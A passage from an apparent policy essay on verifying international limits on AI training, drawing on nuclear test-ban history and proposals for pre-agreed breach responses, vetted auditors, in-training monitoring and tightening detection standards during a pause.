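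Doubt can also be useful to people who oppose an agreement for other reasons. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from seismologists, who could not always tell a test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments over limits on AI training, with opponents presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

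### Preparing the response in advance

Daley therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. These would be graduated, starting with closer inspection or the loss of access to the other party's market. Monitoring would have to happen during training, since a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Koch and colleagues recommended much the same for arms control, and the case for it is stronger for AI because there is so much less time to respond.

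The AI Futures Project proposes that governments and companies try out limits on AI development before they need them, so that working versions are ready to use immediately. They would also choose and vet auditors and settle what those auditors could see. If the United States and China had to act without this preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. That would be quick, but so expensive that leaders would have a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

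Some of this work could begin without a treaty. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures. Daley suggests joint technical tests and points to a group of scientists who developed methods for detecting nuclear explosions long before governments agreed to the 1996 test ban. That group worked for two decades, and Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would need much shorter cycles.

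Governments would also have to know how much time they had. People at MIRI have discussed running a closely supervised "shadow" project, with about as many chips as a violator might have hidden, to show how far such a violator could have got. The team is undecided, because the project would develop the AI that the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan suggests a simpler precaution, a detection standard that becomes stricter as the pause goes on. An agreement could also tighten the limit on response time, from five months at the start to three by the seventh month, in line with the baseline figures. The limit would reach zero in month 18.9, so a longer pause would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in chips.
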